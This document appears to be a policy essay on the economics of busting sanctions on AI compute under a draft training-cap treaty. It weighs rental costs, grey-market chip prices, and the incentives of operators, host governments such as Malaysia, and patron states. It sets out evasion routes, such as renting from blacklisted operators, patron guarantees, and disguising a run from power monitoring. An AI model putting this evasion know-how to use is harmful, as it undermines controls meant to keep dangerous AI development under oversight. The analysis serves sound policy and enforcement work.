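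The Commerce Department also has few people to check buyers. It made 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and officers posted at embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Members of Congress put the number of those officers at 11, or nearly 150 checks each. The department's investigations led to 65 criminal convictions that year, for goods of every kind. Two senators want to extend the time limit for such cases from five years to ten, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. They said that Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute. A sanctioned project could train its model several times in that period.

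### What a cloud operator could charge

A project that rents computing power needs no broker. If an H100 again performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 69 million H100-hours.

Completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A sanctioned project would probably have to pay more, so the table adds 50 per cent as an illustration.

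| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost with a 50% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 | $1.9 million | $2.9 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29,000 | $190 million | $285 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 290,000 | $1.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

Reaching the draft treaty's cap would cost less than many houses in London or San Francisco. A large company or a medium-sized government could afford even the run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

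The estimate depends somewhat on the price used. At the median advertised rate in the same week, $3.53, the middle run would cost $245 million before any premium. Nebius, a large cloud company, raised its list price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026), which would bring the run to $312 million. One-year contracts are cheaper, at $2.35 in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

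Renting would also be far cheaper than smuggling. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that resellers in China were asking about $3 million in late 2026 for a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips. If each B300 does the work of 2.3 H100s, replacing 29,000 H100s would take about 1,600 servers and cost $4.8 billion. The buyer would still own the servers after the run, but a project that needs only one model would have little use for them.

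For the operator, the gain is smaller than the rent. Other customers would gladly take the same machines. H100 rental prices rose about 35 per cent during 2026 and H200 prices 160 per cent, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An operator that could lawfully earn $190 million gains only the $95 million premium by choosing the sanctioned project. Suppose that discovery would cost it the premium and a year's ordinary rent on those 29,000 chips, which is about $695 million. The break-even chance is then

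95 ÷ (95 + 695) ≈ 12%.

An operator that sanctioning states have already blacklisted has more reason to serve a sanctioned project. If its lawful customers have left, its machines would otherwise sit idle, so it would gain almost all of the $285 million after paying about $10 million for electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. It has also lost access to new American chips, so a second blacklisting would do little further harm. Blacklisting an operator without also securing its chips could therefore give a sanctioned project a willing supplier.

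Something like this may have been happening on a smaller scale since the American rule of November 2026. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs note saying that Southeast Asian operators were putting unusual numbers of B300s up for sale or rent to reduce their exposure. Most operators will presumably find lawful customers elsewhere, but one with loans to repay and no buyer might accept a client it would once have refused.

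### A host government's balance sheet

Malaysia is a useful example because it has a large data centre industry and close trade links with the United States. Nothing suggests that its government wants to host a forbidden project.

The tax from one run would be modest. If half of the $285 million rent were profit, Malaysia's 24 per cent corporate tax would bring in about $34 million. The run would use roughly 97 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth about $10 million at ten cents each, close to the country's average tariff. The government might also demand a fee for its protection. If it took the operator's whole premium of $95 million, it would collect less than $140 million in total, since the fee would reduce the taxable profit and most of the electricity income would be spent generating the power.

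The run would attract little investment if it used machines that were already there. A purpose-built site would create some construction work, but most of its cost would be chips, and that money would go abroad. By comparison, Microsoft, Google and Oracle promised in 2024 to invest a combined $10.7 billion in Malaysia. A promised investment isn't government income, and the companies would not necessarily cancel all of it. But if its loss cost the country only a tenth of that amount, the break-even chance would be

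140 ÷ (140 + 1,070) ≈ 12%.

For a project that uses about 40 megawatts, the government would have to expect at least an 88 per cent chance of keeping the secret.

Malaysia's trade is worth much more than its data centres. The United States imported about $52.5 billion of Malaysian goods in 2024, or $144 million a day. The most the government could collect from the run is therefore about equal to one day of these exports. The export figures measure sales rather than profit, and many of the goods contain imported parts. Still, a 1 per cent chance of losing half of these exports would mean an expected loss of more than $260 million in sales a year.

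It is less certain that senders would punish a whole country. In September 2026, the US Congress passed a bill that provides for tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imports from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas. The same ceiling applies to the five countries that do most to help Russia evade oil sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Congress Passes New Russian Sanctions Bill Providing Additional Tariff Authority* (2026). A similar law for AI would be a serious threat to Malaysia. But the president can waive the tariffs, and KSL's *House passes Russia sanctions bill championed by Graham, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that opponents complained the bill made this too easy. The United States has often excused useful partners, as it did with Dubai's traders and Turkey's Halkbank, and a host government might hope for the same treatment.

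Suppliers can act faster than governments. Ten days after the November rule, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Freedom Bunker, and financing for data centres with Chinese links began to shrink. None of the four countries had broken a treaty, and many of the affected companies had probably done nothing wrong. A government that knowingly hosted a banned project would have to expect at least the same treatment, and its universities, banks and start-ups would lose their supply as well as the project's operator losing its own.

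An attack is the least likely loss and the hardest to estimate. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let members sabotage or bomb a data centre in a country that had not joined. An attack could destroy the chips, which would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and might also damage the power grid, kill staff and frighten away investors. On these figures, Malaysia would be unwise to take the project. A country with few American customers and no large data centre industry has much less to lose, but it would also struggle to supply the chips.

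### What a patron state wants

A patron may pay the project instead of charging it. In return it might get a copy of the finished model to use in weapons design, hacking or intelligence work. Or it might settle for harming a rival, for example if the project's success caused the rival's treaty to collapse.

A fine designed for traders hardly affects this calculation. Suppose a patron values the model at $10 billion, an invented figure, and pays the whole $285 million for the run. It gains about $9.7 billion if the project succeeds and loses $285 million if senders stop it, so it can expect to profit unless the chance of failure exceeds 97 per cent. If senders who stopped the project could somehow also collect a fine of four times that cost, $1.14 billion, the break-even chance of failure would still be 87 per cent. For comparison, $285 million is less than 0.3 per cent of what Russia spent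 on its military in 2023.

A patron can also reduce the losses (*L*) that others risk by serving the project. It can compensate a broker whose chips are seized, refuse to extradite the people involved, and buy an operator's output after foreign customers leave. The trade may then look like ordinary profiteering to the sanctioning states, even though no trader would have taken the risk without the patron's guarantee.

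The patron's case is weakest on the value of the model. By most estimates, companies had trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025, and the draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. A patron that wanted something better would need improved methods or a bigger run. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would cost $2.9 billion with the premium, and its 290,000 H100s would need around 400 megawatts. Few patrons could supply that many chips themselves, and none could do so without attracting attention.

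The project and its patron would also have trouble trusting each other. Whoever controls the machines can copy the model, so the patron could take it and drop the project's staff. The staff could also leave with their own copy and sell it to somebody else. North Korea and Russia avoided this problem because they could exchange shells for oil in instalments, with each checking what the other delivered, whereas a trained model arrives all at once.

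Senders could also offer a patron or host a better deal than the sanctioned project does. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding states that join the treaty with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state would then have more to lose by helping a forbidden project, because it would forfeit those rewards. This would work well on a government that wants AI mainly for its economy, but one that wants an advantage over the treaty's leading members couldn't get it this way.

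### Stricter enforcement raises the premium

So far the broker's selling price has stayed fixed while the penalties changed. In practice, higher risk drives some brokers out of business, and those who remain can charge more. Economists call the extra profit a scarcity rent, because it exists only while the goods are hard to get. Public-choice economists, who study how private interests shape government policy, have applied the idea to sanctions since the 1980s. They point out that whoever controls a scarce supply profits from the sanctions and may want them to continue.

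The break-even formula also gives the margin that a broker needs. If a fine is *k* times the purchase price, and the broker would lose the goods as well, the profit as a share of that price must be at least

*p*(1 + *k*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

A supplier with a 25 per cent chance of being caught and losing the goods needs a markup of 33 per cent to break even. A fine of twice the goods' value raises that markup to 100 per cent, and a fine of four times their value raises it to 167 per cent. A higher fine therefore stops the trade only if buyers refuse to pay the higher price.

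Many Chinese buyers have not refused. The price of a B300 server rose from about 15 million yuan to 22 million within a few months in late 2026, or from roughly $2 million to $3 million. Similar servers cost between $770,000 and $1.2 million in the United States. Take a broker who pays the top American price and sells at the Chinese one:

| | Twofold fine | Fourfold fine |
|---|---|---|
| Selling at about $2 million | 19% | 12% |
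| Selling at $3 million | 33% | 23% |

Doubling the fine at the old price would have cut the break-even chance from 19 to 12 per cent. At the new price, the break-even chance is 23 per cent even with the doubled fine, so the rise in price more than cancels the stricter penalty.

The November rule probably caused some of this increase, since it closed the main lawful alternative to smuggling. But it wasn't the only cause, because the same server had already risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to more than 8 million in June. The latest prices come from three resellers, who may quote high figures to attract sellers or hurry buyers. The rule also seems to have made chips cheaper to rent elsewhere. B300 rents in the United States fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. If the chips themselves also got cheaper there, brokers would gain from both a lower purchase price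 and a higher resale price.

Enforcement still makes chips harder to get. Resellers told the South China Morning Post that deliveries were taking several weeks or longer, and one in Shenzhen said that B300s had long been out of stock. Being willing to pay doesn't help a buyer who can't find any chips. Higher prices also force a project with a fixed budget to buy fewer chips, and a small company may give up altogether. Enforcement works less well against a well-funded project that needs a fixed number of chips once, because it can keep raising its offer until somebody accepts.

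Sanctioning states can reduce the extra profit from sanctions busting by giving harmless users a lawful source. A university or hospital that can rent monitored machines has no reason to bid for smuggled ones, so brokers lose part of their market. China's small refineries made a similar switch in 2026, from Iranian oil to cheaper crude from elsewhere. But a project with a forbidden purpose would have no lawful source, so it would still pay whatever the remaining brokers asked.

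### A host bears only part of the harm

Supporters of a training cap believe that a forbidden model could harm people everywhere. A host government collects all of its own fees but, if the harm falls evenly, suffers only its own population's share. Malaysia has about 0.43 per cent of the world's people. A government of that size that counted only harm to its own citizens would accept $140 million for any run whose expected harm to the world was less than

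$140 million ÷ 0.0043 ≈ $33 billion.

The host would still come out ahead even if the rest of the world lost more than 200 times what the host gained. A smaller country would accept even larger losses to the rest of the world for the same money. The United States and China have more reason to take the danger into account because their populations are large, although even China has only about a sixth of the world's people.

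The conclusion changes if the danger is extinction. Suppose that a government believed a run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. Its own expected loss would be

35 million ÷ 100,000 = 350 lives,

and $140 million would come to $400,000 for each of them. Few governments would knowingly agree to that, even without counting the other 82,000 expected deaths abroad. Many researchers think that the danger from advanced AI as a whole is far greater than 1 in 100,000. For a host that shares their view, its small share of the world's population is no reason to take the risk.

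A host is therefore most likely to go ahead if it doubts the danger or thinks the run is too small to matter. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might indeed be no more dangerous than those already in use, and its developers would say so. The host would have to rely on their word or on its own experts, and the $285 million the project has to spend would give it a reason to believe the developers. Some governments might also reason that refusing would lose them the money without making anyone safer, because the project would find another host. That argument is sound only if another host is available.

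### Why busting might not pay

Chips, memory and network equipment fail often in large training runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 220 of which came from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, 29,000 chips would have around 720 such faults in 100 days. Not every fault requires a new chip, but an operator cut off from Nvidia and its distributors would soon be taking parts from working machines.

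Withholding spare parts would put far more pressure on a permanent compute haven than on a host that needs to stay open for only a few months. An operator that set aside 3 per cent of its chips as spares could probably finish a 100-day run without any deliveries. A haven that hoped to serve customers for ten years would need a steady supply of replacements, and the companies that make them are mostly in countries likely to enforce a limit.

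The power supply causes problems sooner. A site using 40 megawatts needs a substation, large cooling equipment and a contract with the power company. Scher and colleagues include power monitoring among the ways to find undeclared chips. A project with only 1,000 chips would be easier to hide, but it would need eight years for the same run, and the operator would again depend on spare parts during that time. Inspectors cannot tell from power use alone what the machines are computing, so an operator could claim to be running existing models for ordinary customers. That claim would be hard to maintain if the host refused to admit inspectors who asked to see the customers.

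A sanctioned project is also a short-term customer. Dubai's merchants could justify the risk of supplying Iran because they expected the trade to last for decades. A sanctioned project needs its machines for perhaps 100 days and then leaves with its model. A 50 per cent premium over that time is worth only 50 days of ordinary rent, so if a penalty leaves the same machines idle for two months, the operator would have earned more by refusing.

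The operator would also have difficulty collecting the money. Few banks would knowingly transfer $285 million for a customer under secondary sanctions, and the operator could hardly ask a foreign court to enforce the contract. It would want payment in advance, perhaps in cryptocurrency, but the project might hesitate to prepay a stranger who could switch off the machines.

But a short project also gives senders little time to respond. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after beginning its investigation. If an operator is paid before the run starts and penalized two years later or never, a single run can be very profitable. The estimates above suggest that most established operators, and a host like Malaysia, would lose by busting sanctions only if senders can find a large run within weeks and enforce the penalty.
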